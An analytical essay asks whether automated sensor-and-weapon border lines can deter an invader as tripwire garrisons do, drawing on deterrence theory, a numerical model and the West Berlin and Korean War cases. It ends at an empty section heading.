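# Whether Automated Border Defenses Can Serve as Credible Tripwires

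## How a tripwire is supposed to deter

A tripwire force is a group of soldiers, too small to stop an attack, that a government stations on an ally's territory where an invader would have to fight them. Their deaths would put pressure on their government to enter the war, and an invader who foresees this may decide not to attack. The best-known case is the American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that what those troops could do, bluntly, was die. Strategists have also used the term for American troops in South Korea and for the NATO battalions that moved into Poland and the Baltic states after 2016.

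An automated border defense is a line of sensors and weapons that detects intruders, and may fire on them, with few or no soldiers present. South Korea and Israel have built lines of this kind, and NATO is planning one on its frontier with Russia and Belarus. Where machines take over a post, an attacker no longer has to kill anybody to get past it. This makes soldiers safer, but it is a problem for the theory of the tripwire, which relies on the prospect of their deaths to deter an attack.

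### Raising the alarm and implicating the guarantor

A literal tripwire is an alarm that sets off a flare when somebody walks into it. A frontier garrison can also raise an alarm, since its sentries will report an armored column when they see one. Its other job is to involve the guarantor, the state that has promised to defend the ally, in any conflict.

In 1961 Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist who wrote some of the first systematic work on deterrence, argued that the purpose of a tripwire was to involve nuclear powers from outside continental Europe through "something stronger than a treaty contract". Its point, he wrote, "is not to show that an attack has taken place", since a Soviet invasion of West Germany would have been obvious without a garrison there. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) recalls Snyder's comparison of the troops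 to a "plate-glass window" that an aggressor has to shatter on the way in. The glass cannot stop the aggressor, but it cannot be broken quietly, and its owner will find the damage hard to overlook.

Machines can raise the alarm, probably better than tired sentries. They may also help in cases that Snyder's remark fits less well, such as when a few dozen men without insignia cross a river at night. Governments may argue for days about whether that was an attack, and recorded sensor data could shorten the argument. But none of this gives the guarantor a new reason to fight, so the open question is whether automated borders can implicate the guarantor in the conflict.

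The word "tripwire" is now also used more loosely, which blurs this distinction. Sacks, an officer in the US Marine Corps Reserve, imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons coded to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. He calls this "Tripwire Deterrence" when the weapons work predictably and the approaching side knows it. Such a blockade makes a local clash close to certain, but whether a government that has lost some unmanned boats then goes to war is a separate question, and the one Snyder cared about.

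### Extended deterrence, denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an action will do it more harm than good. Sacks separates direct deterrence, which protects a state's own territory, from extended deterrence, which protects an ally's. Extended deterrence is harder to make believable. Few attackers doubt that a country will fight for its own cities, but they have some reason to doubt that it will fight for an ally's, especially if the attacker has nuclear weapons. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, describes how American governments after 1945 struggled with this doubt, since a president might well abandon an ally rather than risk the destruction of the United States. Treaties did not remove the doubt, and on Reiter's reading every alliance since 1945 has left its members some room to stay out of a war without violating the text.

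A defender can deter by denial or by punishment. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, defines deterrence by denial as convincing an adversary that it cannot achieve its objective, and deterrence by punishment as convincing it that it will lose more than it gains. *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, by the Japanese colonel Yamashita, follows Snyder in describing the weakness of each. Punishment threatens enormous damage, but an attacker will think it less likely because whoever carries it out may suffer the same in return. Denial through resistance on the ground threatens less damage but is much more likely to happen, and an attacker can estimate it fairly well from public information about the defending forces.

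A tripwire force is meant to deter through the threat of punishment, even though it consists of soldiers at the front. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), such forces stand in harm's way "to activate retaliation rather than to inflict pain". They do not affect whether the attack succeeds. Any deterrent effect comes from making the attacker think punishment is more likely.

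An automated line is a less clear case because its designers usually want it to stop or slow an intruder, which is denial. If its guns and drones did that well enough, what the guarantor does afterwards would matter much less.

### The fait accompli

Tripwires have the most trouble deterring a fait accompli, a quick seizure that leaves the defender to choose between accepting it and starting a larger war. A briefing published by NSI (2018), an American research firm, describes three ways a state can get its neighbor's land. It can defeat the neighbor and dictate terms, as Iraq tried to do in Kuwait in 1990. It can demand the land and threaten an attack, as Germany did over the Sudetenland in 1938. Or it can take a limited piece and bet that nobody will fight to recover it, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014. The briefing compares this last method to grabbing a wallet instead of demanding it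 at gunpoint. The grabber wants to avoid a fight but has done nothing to disable the victim.

Small seizures of this kind are now the most common form of conquest. The political scientist Dan Altman has counted them, and the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, reports that before 1945 states attempting conquest often began a war and then tried to occupy large territories, while challengers today more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war. Defense planners use the term more loosely. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy, objects that most of the Baltic and Taiwan scenarios that worry American planners involve the conquest of whole states, which has been exceedingly rare since the Second World War.

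A garrison can only stand in a few places, so it matters whether an attacker wants one border town or the whole country. An attacker who wants one town can pick one without foreign soldiers in it, so none of the guarantor's soldiers die. One who wants the whole country will probably run into the garrison, but may hope to finish before help arrives. The guarantor would then have to retake ground it had planned to hold, which is usually harder. A line of sensors and weapons could run the length of the frontier and cover the small towns, but it is much less clear whether it would hold against an army.

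### Why a bluffer avoids a costly signal

A government can easily promise to defend an ally, whether or not it would really fight. It gains either way if the attacker believes the promise, so the attacker learns little from hearing it. International relations scholars usually argue that a credible signal must involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a threat credible. It can sink costs by doing something now, such as mobilizing troops, that is expensive whatever happens later. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it fails to follow through, for instance because voters would punish a leader who made a public threat and then dropped it. A government that ties its hands loses little or nothing if no challenge comes.

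A numerical example may help explain why a bluffer avoids each. Two governments would each lose 12 by going to war. One values the ally at 15 and would fight. The other values it at 6 and would not fight, but wants the attacker to believe it would.

If the signal is a base that costs 7 to build, the bluffer will not build it, even if it were certain to keep the attacker away, because the ally is worth only 6 to the bluffer. The resolved government comes out ahead by 8 if the attacker stays home. The base costs both governments the same amount, and it separates them because they value the ally differently.

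Suppose instead that the signal is a public pledge, and that a government loses 5 if it breaks the pledge. If nobody attacks, the pledge has no effect on either government's payoff. If somebody attacks, the resolved government fights, as it would have done anyway, and never loses the 5. The bluffer breaks the pledge, because that loses it 5 and fighting would leave it 6 worse off. Pledging therefore leaves the resolved government almost no worse off, but it is a bad choice for the bluffer if an attack is likely enough.

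If the loss from breaking the pledge rises to 10, the government that never wanted the war will fight, because fighting means a loss of only 6. Strong hand-tying can thus make a bluffer fight, which makes the threat both more believable and more dangerous. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Fearon also noted as a puzzle that the reasoning ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

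Real signals seldom only sink costs or only tie hands, and Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that a tripwire force does both. The government sinks costs because it pays to move and maintain the troops, and accepts some risk to them, whether or not war comes. It ties its hands because the deployment changes the political consequences of staying out of a later war. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costs by when the sender pays them and whether they depend on what the sender later does, which yields Fearon's two signals and two more. Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will go on paying in the future, such as the upkeep of a tripwire force. By Quek's rough estimate, maintaining one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. Reducible costs are paid now, but the sender can recover them later by carrying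 out the threat. In Quek's experiments, a low-cost signal was more credible than a free one only for reducible costs. The other three types gained credibility only when the cost was high.

On this view, an automated line keeps some of what a garrison signals. Somebody has to buy and install it, then repair it every winter, and a line that cost several billion would be a considerable sunk cost. But it may not tie a government's hands the way a garrison does, through what strategists call the hostage effect, the pressure on a government to fight because its own people have died or are in danger.

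Reiter doubts that small garrisons create much commitment to fight. Governments dislike tying their hands, Reiter argues, because doing so gives up the freedom to stay out of "the wrong war". When they send small contingents abroad, they have other purposes and know that they can still back out. Opponents, in turn, often do not believe that the deaths of a small contingent would trigger a demand for revenge. If Reiter is right, replacing soldiers with machines loses less commitment than the theory suggests. But a garrison can also tie a government's hands unintentionally, and deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of whether the government will fight.

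### What an automated border defense consists of

Most designs combine a few layers. Cameras, thermal imagers, radars and sensors in the ground or on a fence detect movement. Software filters out false alarms, such as deer and blowing branches, and passes the remaining detections to a control room. The weapons are guns in fixed turrets, armed drones or mines that an operator can trigger. Fences and ditches slow intruders long enough for the other layers to work. The system still needs operators, technicians who go out to the fence, and a reserve force that moves up when a position fails.

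Systems differ in who decides to shoot. In remote operation, a person watching a screen picks the target and fires, perhaps from many kilometers away. In human-supervised fire, the machine selects and attacks the target while an operator watches and can call it off. In full autonomy, the machine does the same with nobody positioned to intervene. Sacks defines lethal autonomous weapons as platforms able to select, target and engage an adversary with minimal human input. This excludes remotely operated guns but includes supervised weapons, at least if "autonomous" means that the weapon attacks without a further human decision, since a supervised weapon can attack without the operator doing anything. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires designs that leave people appropriate oversight of the use of force, a phrase open to broad interpretation.

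The hostage effect depends more on where the people are than on how the weapons are controlled. A remotely operated gun puts a soldier in the attacker's path if its operator is in a bunker behind the fence, but if the operator is in the capital, it puts no more soldiers there than a fully autonomous gun would. Ownership also matters, because if the guarantor's ally owns and runs the line, an attacker can destroy all of it without damaging anything that belongs to the guarantor.

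### A worked example

The numbers below are arbitrary, and only the relations between them matter. An attacker gains 10 by seizing some territory if nobody responds, and loses 30 if the guarantor does. Write p for the chance of a response. The attacker then expects

10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p,

which is positive as long as p is below 0.25. This is a case of a formula by Alexander George, another theorist of deterrence, which Yamashita reproduces: deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, with C and R the cost and damage that the aggressor would suffer and B its benefit. Here C + R is 30 and B is 10.

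The guarantor responds if the cost of war, c, is less than v + a. The value of the ally to the guarantor is v, which is 6. The term a is the extra cost to the guarantor of ignoring its own losses, through angry voters and a damaged reputation, so it puts a number on the hostage effect. Sterbenz and Trager use a similar condition, in which a state will fight if the good in dispute, multiplied by its chance of winning, is worth more than the war costs. (In the example v already allows for the chance of winning.) The guarantor knows its own c. The attacker knows only that c lies between 5 and 15, with every value equally likely, and so estimates

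p = (6 + a − 5)/10 = (1 + a)/10.

With no garrison, the guarantor has no losses to ignore, so a, the penalty for ignoring them, is 0. The probability that the guarantor fights, p, is then 0.1, and the attacker goes ahead. If the attack would kill the guarantor's soldiers and the penalty for ignoring their deaths is 5, p rises to 0.6 and the attacker does not attack. If the attack would only wreck the guarantor's machines and the penalty for ignoring that is 0.5, p is 0.15 and the attacker goes ahead.

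The threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a = 1.5, which is below the 5 assumed for soldiers. So a skeptic about tripwires only has to claim that the attacker expects soldiers' deaths to have a weak effect, not that governments and voters are indifferent to them. By the same arithmetic, a believer in machine tripwires has to assume a reaction to wreckage much stronger than 0.5.

If deterrence fails, the garrison can also draw the guarantor into a war it would otherwise have stayed out of. With a = 5, the guarantor fights whenever c is below 11, but without the dead soldiers it would have fought only when c was below 6. The deaths therefore change its decision for values of c from 6 to 11, half of the whole range. Reiter thinks governments take care to avoid being drawn into war this way.

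So far the machines have only been something to break. Now let them defeat the attack with probability d, at a cost of 5 to the attacker, and suppose that the guarantor faces a decision only if they fail. With p = 0.15 the attacker expects

(1 − d)(10 − 40 × 0.15) − 5d = 4 − 9d,

and the attack stops paying once d exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44. A line of machines that does almost nothing to commit the guarantor can therefore still deter, if the attacker thinks it has nearly an even chance of holding. The next table gives the same calculation for other values of a.

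| What the attack would destroy | a | p | Attacker's expected gain if d = 0 | d needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the guarantor's | 0 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.55 |
| The guarantor's machines | 0.5 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Machines whose loss matters more | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.29 |
| The guarantor's soldiers | 5 | 0.60 | −14 | 0 |

The dispute over automated tripwires is about the quantities a and d. People who think machines cannot serve as tripwires mostly make a claim about a, that no public will go to war over broken equipment. People who want to build the lines can accept this and still argue that d is high enough. Evidence about how publics react to dead soldiers and lost drones helps estimate a, and the performance of real automated borders under attack helps estimate d.

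The d required in the example depends heavily on how much the attacker loses when an attack fails. If it sends expendable drones and loses only 1 when they fail, its expected gain becomes 4 − 5d, and d has to exceed 0.8 to deter it. The example also fixes the range of c, though Sterbenz and Trager argue that autonomous weapons can reduce a strong state's losses in a war against a weak one, which would raise p.

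A fait accompli, by contrast, raises c. Suppose the attacker has dug in before the guarantor decides, and this raises the range of c by 3, to between 8 and 18. The garrison's p falls from 0.6 to 0.3, barely enough to deter. For the machines, p falls to zero because 6.5 is now below the lowest possible c, and d would have to exceed 2/3. Machines that only delayed the attacker until the guarantor decided would therefore have some value, even if they never defeated anyone.

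The two quantities, d and p, may also not be independent. Snyder, as Yamashita reports, thought that enough local defense to prevent an early fait accompli made punishment more credible, since nobody expects an attacker to give back what it already holds. But a very large local defense had the opposite effect, because it suggested a wish to avoid using strategic nuclear weapons at all. For NATO, the turning point was around 40 divisions. Snyder also worried that a long conventional war would give leaders time to become wary. An automated line could have the same problem if the attacker took it as a sign that the guarantor meant to leave the fighting to the machines. The resulting drop in p would then offset some of the gain in d.

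## The West Berlin garrison

West Berlin is the usual example of a successful tripwire. Its garrison had almost no chance of holding the city, so in the terms of the worked example, d was close to zero and any deterrent effect had to come through p, the attacker's estimate of the chance that the guarantor would fight. The United States, Britain and France had each occupied a part of Berlin since 1945. Their sectors formed an enclave of about two million people deep inside the Soviet zone, which became East Germany in 1949. By the 1960s the three countries kept about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, some 7,000 of them American.

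Much larger Soviet forces surrounded the garrison. In 1948 the United States had two divisions on occupation duty in all of Germany, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and well over a hundred at home (Avey, *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, 2019). Egon Bahr, a West Berlin radio commentator who later advised Chancellor Willy Brandt, thought the defenders could have held out for five to seven hours (Deutsche Welle, *West Berlin targeted*, 2010). The American military governor, General Lucius Clay, wrote in 1948 that there was "no practicability in maintaining our position in Berlin". He still wanted to stay because the city had become a symbol of American intent and leaving would damage American prestige in Europe (AICGS, *Alliance Relations and Berlin*, 2021).

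### Schelling's argument

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained why such a hopeless position might still deter. He began with the problem of extended deterrence, which is that an opponent may expect a government to reconsider when the time comes to fight for somebody else's territory. He argued that the government has to get into a position where it cannot back down, or where backing down would do it too much harm.

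The American troops in Berlin put the United States in a position where it could not back down from a Soviet attack. The Soviet army could overrun the city, but only by fighting the troops, and many of them would die because they had nowhere to withdraw to. They stood for the pride, honor and reputation of the American government, which therefore could not treat their loss as a local setback, and the war would go on in some form. Soviet leaders could foresee this, and the decision to start lay with them. Schelling compared this kind of situation to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which holds responsible whichever party could still have avoided a collision. A side that can no longer avoid the collision has an advantage, because only its opponent can prevent it.

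In his account, Western forces would try to hold the city, then restore the boundary, then perhaps reconquer what they had lost, and at some stage the fight would no longer be about Berlin. The West threatened "to initiate a process that may quickly get out of hand", not to launch a nuclear war as soon as the garrison fell. This threat was easier to believe because a Soviet leader only had to think that the Americans would start fighting and that neither side could be sure of stopping.

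The deaths and the honor in this argument require human beings, but other parts of it depend on geography. West Berlin was surrounded, so the troops could not leave, and it was small. On a long frontier a defender can dismiss the loss of a village, and Schelling describes how an opponent can exploit this with "salami tactics", taking slices too thin to be worth a war. He thought West Berlin was too small for the West to ignore the loss of even a thin slice. Its boundaries were also clearly defined, so there was little doubt about which line the Western troops were there to hold. The commitment was weaker where the line was less clear. There was some jockeying over whether the West would defend Steinstücken, a scrap of West Berlin cut off from the rest by East German territory.

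A commitment can also rest on reputation, which does not depend on anyone dying or on the defended place being a small city. Schelling thought the United States stayed committed to Berlin mainly because, if Soviet leaders scared it into leaving, they would stop believing its threats elsewhere. Abandoning any other place that an American government had loudly promised to defend would have the same effect.

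His evidence that all this worked was that the Soviets "have not dared to cross that frontier". They did not cross it, but they may have had other reasons for staying on their side.

### The blockade and the Wall

Moscow challenged the Western position in Berlin twice, and both times it used means that did not require its soldiers to attack Western ones.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and river routes between Berlin and western Germany. The Western powers had just introduced a new currency in their zones, but Stalin's larger worry was their plan for a West German state. He hoped to force negotiations over that plan or make the Western position in Berlin untenable. According to *To Save a City*, a history of the airlift, Soviet plans to interfere with Western access existed by 19 March, three months before the currency reform.

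The Western powers flew in supplies, and according to Avey, the Soviet side did little to stop them. Closing the air corridors would have meant sending up fighters and firing first. Soviet officers did not even jam the radars, and they kept working with Western officials at the center that managed the air routes. The ground blockade was partial, since food and coal from the Soviet zone still reached West Berlin through legal trade and the black market. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having prevented the creation of a West German state.

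Schelling compared a blockade to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity instead of throwing the tenant out. An invasion is a sudden act that demands a response, but "nobody dies or gets hurt from the initial effects of a blockade". A blockade gets around a commitment to fight because the other side doesn't have to start fighting on any particular day.

The second crisis began in November 1958, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a peace treaty and take their troops out of West Berlin, which would become a "free city". Uhl and Wagner (2003), in *Ulbricht, Chruschtschow und die Mauer*, an edition of East German and Soviet documents, judge that he expected the West to give way eventually rather than risk a war. George and Smoke (1974) point out that the United States had not reinforced its position in Berlin before the deadline note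 arrived, despite considerable warning. Diplomacy followed, and the deadline lapsed.

Nearly 200,000 people left East Germany in 1960 and almost 160,000 in the first seven and a half months of 1961, most of them through Berlin. President Kennedy's government insisted on "three essentials": the presence of Western troops, free access to the city, and its ability to survive. East German officers drafted ways to violate them. Their plans from the summer of 1961 for taking control of air traffic included barrage balloons, blocking flights and radio jamming, which Soviet forces would have had to carry out.

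The Wall, begun on 13 August 1961, violated none of the three. It stood on the eastern side of the line, East German police units formed the core of its guard force, and the people it stopped were East Germans. Schelling saw it as an opponent exploiting a loophole. The West's commitment to Berlin as a whole was vague enough for Western governments to decide that it did not oblige them to use force. He thought the Wall might not have gone up if the commitment had obliged them to knock it down.

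### Whether there was an attack to deter

Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, conclude from declassified documents that Moscow never intended to invade West Berlin in either crisis. If they are right, the garrison did not deter an attack, and the most famous supposed success of tripwire deterrence is no evidence that tripwires work. In the months before the Wall went up, East German and Soviet leaders discussed refugees, the East German economy and how NATO would react to a closed border. They did not discuss invading the western sectors, even as a contingency.

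Avey cites other archival work that supports them on the first Berlin crisis. The historian Victor Gobarev found that Soviet forces in Germany were not ready to attack at short notice in 1948 because nobody had given them that task.

But Soviet leaders may have had no plan because they did not want to take the city by force, or because they assumed that attacking it meant war with the United States and so had no reason to discuss it. In the second case, deterrence would have worked without leaving any record in the files. One could make the same argument for any tripwire, whatever the evidence, so the argument needs a test that it could fail.

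The best evidence would be a record of a Soviet leader considering force and giving a reason for rejecting it. Such records exist for Korea, where Stalin asked about American troop numbers before backing an invasion. For Berlin in 1948, Avey concedes, Soviet sources are scarce, and there is little direct evidence that leaders weighed an American nuclear response. Missing files also make the lack of evidence harder to interpret. Many East German military documents were destroyed before reunification, according to a German government report published by the Wilson Center, though some 25,000 on Warsaw Pact war planning survived.

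Deutsche Welle describes surviving East German plans to take West Berlin in three days, with lists of politicians, police officers and journalists to arrest. East German troops rehearsed the operation as late as 1988, on a training ground laid out in American, British and French sectors. The military historian Winfried Heinemann found that the plans took full shape only in the early 1970s, so they do not refute Poast and Reiter's account of the two crises. They do show that East Germany could contemplate an attack despite the garrison. They are weaker evidence on whether the garrison deterred one, because they may have been meant for a general European war, in which the Americans would already have been fighting.

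Soviet behavior is better evidence than the missing plans. Moscow spent years demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin and could have removed them within hours, yet in both crises it stopped short of the point where its soldiers would have had to fire on them. Fear of a clash explains this much better than indifference to West Berlin does. Uhl and Wagner report that in late 1960 Khrushchev still thought his forces too weak for a military confrontation over Berlin. He raised arms spending for 1961 by more than 30 percent and told the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, to change nothing at the city's border for the time being. If he had been sure that the West would not fight, he would have had less reason to wait.

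Fear of war with the United States may still have had little to do with the garrison. Stalin was also cautious where there was no American garrison. In 1946 he kept troops in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, then took them out within about two months. He also pressed Turkey for control of the Turkish Straits but let the matter drop. Avey attributes much of this restraint to the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949 and would have applied in Berlin with or without the garrison.

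Berlin differed from Iran and Turkey in that Soviet forces already controlled everything around it. If the Western powers had kept no troops in their sectors, Moscow would hardly have needed an invasion. Officials and police under its control could have taken over the town halls one by one, much as they ran the eastern sector. The garrison's most plausible role was to close off this route, so that taking the city would have required an act of war. This is less than holding the Red Army at bay, as Schelling put it, but more than Poast and Reiter allow. This role does not depend on the Soviet Union ever having planned an assault.

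### Berlin with machines instead of soldiers

If the Western powers had guarded their sectors in 1961 with sensors and remotely operated guns and kept the crews in West Germany, an attacker would still have had to make the first move, across a line at least as clear as the one the troops guarded. The United States would still have promised to defend the city and would still have lost credibility elsewhere by giving it up.

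Replacing the garrison with automated guns would remove the prospect of soldiers' deaths and give the government a graceful way out. Guns in a surrounded city are as trapped as soldiers, but a government can accept losing them. It can disable them remotely, denounce the attack and promise to respond at a time of its own choosing. Schelling thought deterrence usually fails because somebody sees an option that the defender has not eliminated, and abandoning the guns would be such an option.

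He discussed a similar case when he wrote about where to put nuclear missiles. An enemy might attack missiles on ships at sea, he wrote, in circumstances where it would not dare to attack missiles on American soil. One objection to a proposed NATO fleet of missile ships was that an enemy could pick them off "in a way that would not quite provoke reprisal". Unmanned guns in a foreign city would be even easier to attack without provoking reprisal, because those ships would have had crews.

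The city's small size would also matter less. The seizure of even a slice of West Berlin was hard to ignore partly because the attackers would soon run into a Western patrol. If they ran into a camera mast instead, Western governments could call the incident vandalism each time. The guns might kill Soviet soldiers and start a fight, but the demand for revenge would then arise in Moscow rather than in Western capitals, where the hostage effect requires it.

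The two million civilians make the city more valuable to the guarantor, and this added value can partly replace the garrison. In the worked example, deterrence requires v + a to be at least 7.5. With machines, a is only 0.5, so v has to be 7 instead of the 6 assumed there. A city that had become a symbol might well provide that modest increase. But if the attacker could seize the city before the guarantor decided, and this raised the range of c by 3 as before, v would have to be 10.

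West Berliners were also not Americans, and the attacker would not have had to kill many of them. East Germany planned to arrest some and govern the rest. Their presence would also have limited the American response. American nuclear target lists from the 1950s included sites in and around East Berlin, and William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, told The Local that bombing them would have had "disastrous implications for West Berlin".

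Armed machines would have been difficult to use in Berlin, where until August 1961 the boundary between the sectors ran through streets that people crossed every day. A gun that fired on intruders would have killed commuters and refugees, so its owners would have had to keep it from firing, and policemen in plain clothes could then have walked past it. A soldier can block a crossing without shooting anyone, because pushing him aside is already an incident between two governments.

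Automated defenses would not have helped against a blockade either, because the city's inhabitants would still have needed an airlift, as they did in 1948. Each aircraft in that airlift had a crew, so shooting one down meant killing Western airmen, and the Soviet side did not do it. If the cargo aircraft had been unmanned, the Soviet side could have closed the air corridors without killing anyone, and the city would have run out of food even though its automated guns were intact.

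## American troops in Korea since 1949

Korea is a better test than Berlin of whether a garrison deters attack, because the American force there shrank from nearly 20,000 to a few hundred and Soviet records show how Stalin responded. The United States and the Soviet Union had split the former Japanese colony at the 38th parallel in 1945. By the end of 1948 each half had a government that wanted to rule the whole country, and the Soviet troops had left. Kim Il Sung, the North's leader, needed Soviet weapons to invade the South, which gave Stalin a veto.

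### Two refusals and an approval

After Kim asked for naval help at a meeting in Moscow on 5 March 1949, Stalin asked him how many American troops were in the South. Kim said up to 20,000, and the Soviet ambassador, Terentii Shtykov, estimated 15,000 to 20,000. Stalin then asked about the South Korean army, heard that it had about 60,000 men, and jokingly asked whether Kim was afraid of it. The Soviet record, *Notes of the Conversation between Comrade I.V. Stalin and a Governmental Delegation* (1949, Wilson Center Digital Archive), mostly covers loans, trade and railways, and nobody in it proposes an invasion.

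Kim made his request two days later, and Stalin refused. Weathersby (2002), in *Should We Fear This?*, quotes his reasons: the Northern army did not have overwhelming superiority over the South's, American troops were still in the South and "will interfere in case of hostilities", and breaking the Soviet-American agreement on the 38th parallel would give Washington more reason to step in. Stalin advised Kim to wait for the South to attack and then counterattack.

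The American combat troops left in June 1949, which at first worried Stalin. A garrison can restrain an ally as well as an enemy, and he thought Washington was withdrawing this one to give the South Korean army a free hand to invade the North. That summer he ordered the closure of a Soviet naval base in North Korea to stay out of any such war. He had misread the Americans. They had postponed the withdrawal four times for fear that the South would collapse, and the general in charge of their advisers told the South Koreans that if they invaded the North, the advisers would leave and the aid would stop.

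The expected invasion did not come, and in September Kim proposed a smaller operation to seize the Ongjin peninsula, just south of the parallel. Gromyko (1949), in *Telegram from Gromyko to Tunkin at the Soviet Embassy in Pyongyang*, asked whether American troops were still in the South and what the Americans might do if the North attacked. Tunkin (1949), the Soviet chargé d'affaires, replied in *Telegram from Tunkin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* with an official figure of 500 advisers and an unconfirmed intelligence estimate of 900 advisers and 1,500 soldiers and security officers. He advised against the operation because it would probably grow into a full war that the North could not win quickly, which would give the Americans time to help the South. He thought they would probably intervene more decisively in Korea after failing in China. The Soviet leadership refused again on 24 September.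 An earlier draft of the refusal included a warning to Kim that the Americans "will certainly move their troops into South Korea".

Stalin agreed to the invasion in April 1950, when Kim spent most of the month in Moscow. No minutes of their talks have surfaced, but Weathersby reproduces a summary by the Soviet party's international department. Stalin said the Communists had won in China and could now spare troops for Korea, and the Americans had not dared to fight them. He added that China had signed an alliance with the Soviet Union, which now had the atomic bomb, and that information from the United States suggested "the prevailing mood is not to interfere". His conditions were that Mao had to approve, the Soviet Union would not fight, and the war had to be "quick and speedy", so that neither the Southerners nor the Americans had time to organize. Kim promised victory in three days.

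| Date | Americans in the South | What had changed | Stalin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1949 | 15,000 to 20,000 | | No |
| September 1949 | 500 to 2,400 | The combat troops had left | No, even to a limited attack |
| April 1950 | A few hundred | Communist victory in China, the Chinese alliance, more Soviet arms for the North, reports of American reluctance | Yes, if the war was quick and Mao agreed |

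### What the troops had deterred

Poast and Reiter use this sequence as their main evidence that a force must be able to affect the fighting to deter an attack. The 20,000 Americans in Korea in early 1949 made up about a quarter of the troops defending the South, and Stalin saw that they would make a rapid conquest unlikely. The few hundred left in 1950 could not slow an invasion, and the prospect of killing them did not deter him.

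Stalin's insistence on speed supports this reading, because he would have had much less reason to hurry if he had been sure that the United States would stay out. But his refusal of September 1949 is a problem for Poast and Reiter, because the combat troops had already left by then. *Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (2018) counts 48 requests from Kim that Stalin turned down before the end of December 1949. The withdrawal may have been necessary for the invasion, but it was not sufficient.

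Stalin's refusal in March 1949 does not show how the garrison deterred an attack, either. He said the American troops would "interfere", and listed them separately from the balance between the two Korean armies. He may have meant that they would fight well enough to spoil the attack, or that fighting them would bring in the rest of the American military. A force of 20,000 threatened both, so in the terms of the worked example it raised both d and a.

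In September 1949, when almost no American troops were left in Korea to serve as a tripwire, Soviet officials still expected the United States to send an army if the North attacked. They feared this because the North could not win before that army arrived.

### Acheson's speech

The older explanation of the war is that Stalin decided the United States would not fight. On 12 January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that ran through Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines but left out South Korea. Dwight Eisenhower blamed the speech for the invasion during his 1952 presidential campaign, and many historians later agreed that it had given North Korea a "green light". Acheson had also said that people attacked outside the line should first resist on their own and then rely on the United Nations, which is roughly what happened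 in South Korea.

Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, finds almost no trace of the speech in the Soviet documents. Only one released document records Communist leaders discussing it, and there Mao and the Soviet politician Vyacheslav Molotov talked about its remarks on China. Five days after the speech, a drunken Kim pleaded with Shtykov for permission to attack but did not mention it. The historian Bruce Cumings has argued that a mistaken newspaper report even led the North Koreans to think Acheson had included South Korea. However, a former Soviet party official told historians that Stalin studied the speech carefully and was influenced by it. He said this decades later, but the minutes from April are missing, so the lack of evidence in the documents does not settle the matter.

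Stalin may have learned about American reluctance some other way. Weathersby thinks the information Stalin cited in April was probably NSC-48, a secret American policy paper of late December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the defense line, and that a British spy could have passed it to him. This is an inference, but the timing fits. In mid-December Stalin had refused Mao a new treaty because it might give the Americans a pretext to reopen the Yalta agreement, but he changed his mind on 6 January, before Acheson spoke.

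Stalin had only limited confidence that the Americans would stay out. In June 1950 he let the North Koreans use Soviet ships but barred Soviet personnel from taking part, in case their presence gave the Americans a pretext to intervene. He seems to have believed that the Americans probably would not come, and would be too late if they did. A clear American promise to defend South Korea might have undermined the first belief, but nobody in Washington made one. Twenty thousand American soldiers already in the country would have undermined the second, whatever Acheson said.

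### The Americans who remained

The United States failed to deter the invasion of the South on 25 June 1950, but within days President Truman ordered American air and naval forces to help, and ground troops soon followed from Japan.

The advisers had little effect on Stalin's decision or on American entry into the war. Stalin did not mention them when he explained his decision in April. Truman's government entered the war because it saw the invasion as a Soviet challenge that would be repeated elsewhere if it succeeded, not because of the advisers' deaths. In the worked example, this corresponds to v, the value of the ally, which turned out to be much higher than prewar American policy had suggested.

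Supporters of tripwires can reply that tripwires are meant to show an adversary that the United States will fight. If it was going to fight anyway, a brigade on the road to Seoul would have made that clear to Stalin. The American advisers in South Korea were a poor substitute because their job was to train South Korean units, and no American leader had presented them as a pledge to fight. The case is therefore good evidence that a token presence does not deter, but weaker evidence about a small combat force placed visibly in an invader's way.

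Poast and Reiter would answer that Stalin already took intervention seriously and was betting on speed. That is persuasive for June 1950 but less so for the previous autumn, when fear of American intervention helped stop him from backing an invasion. His estimate of American will mattered, and a combat brigade might have kept that estimate high.

North Korea's attempt to win quickly failed. Its troops took Seoul in three days, but the South Korean army and the first American units held the southeastern corner of the country, around the port of Pusan, until reinforcements arrived. Delaying the advance prevented a fait accompli, and machines could in principle have helped do that.

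### Between the border and Seoul

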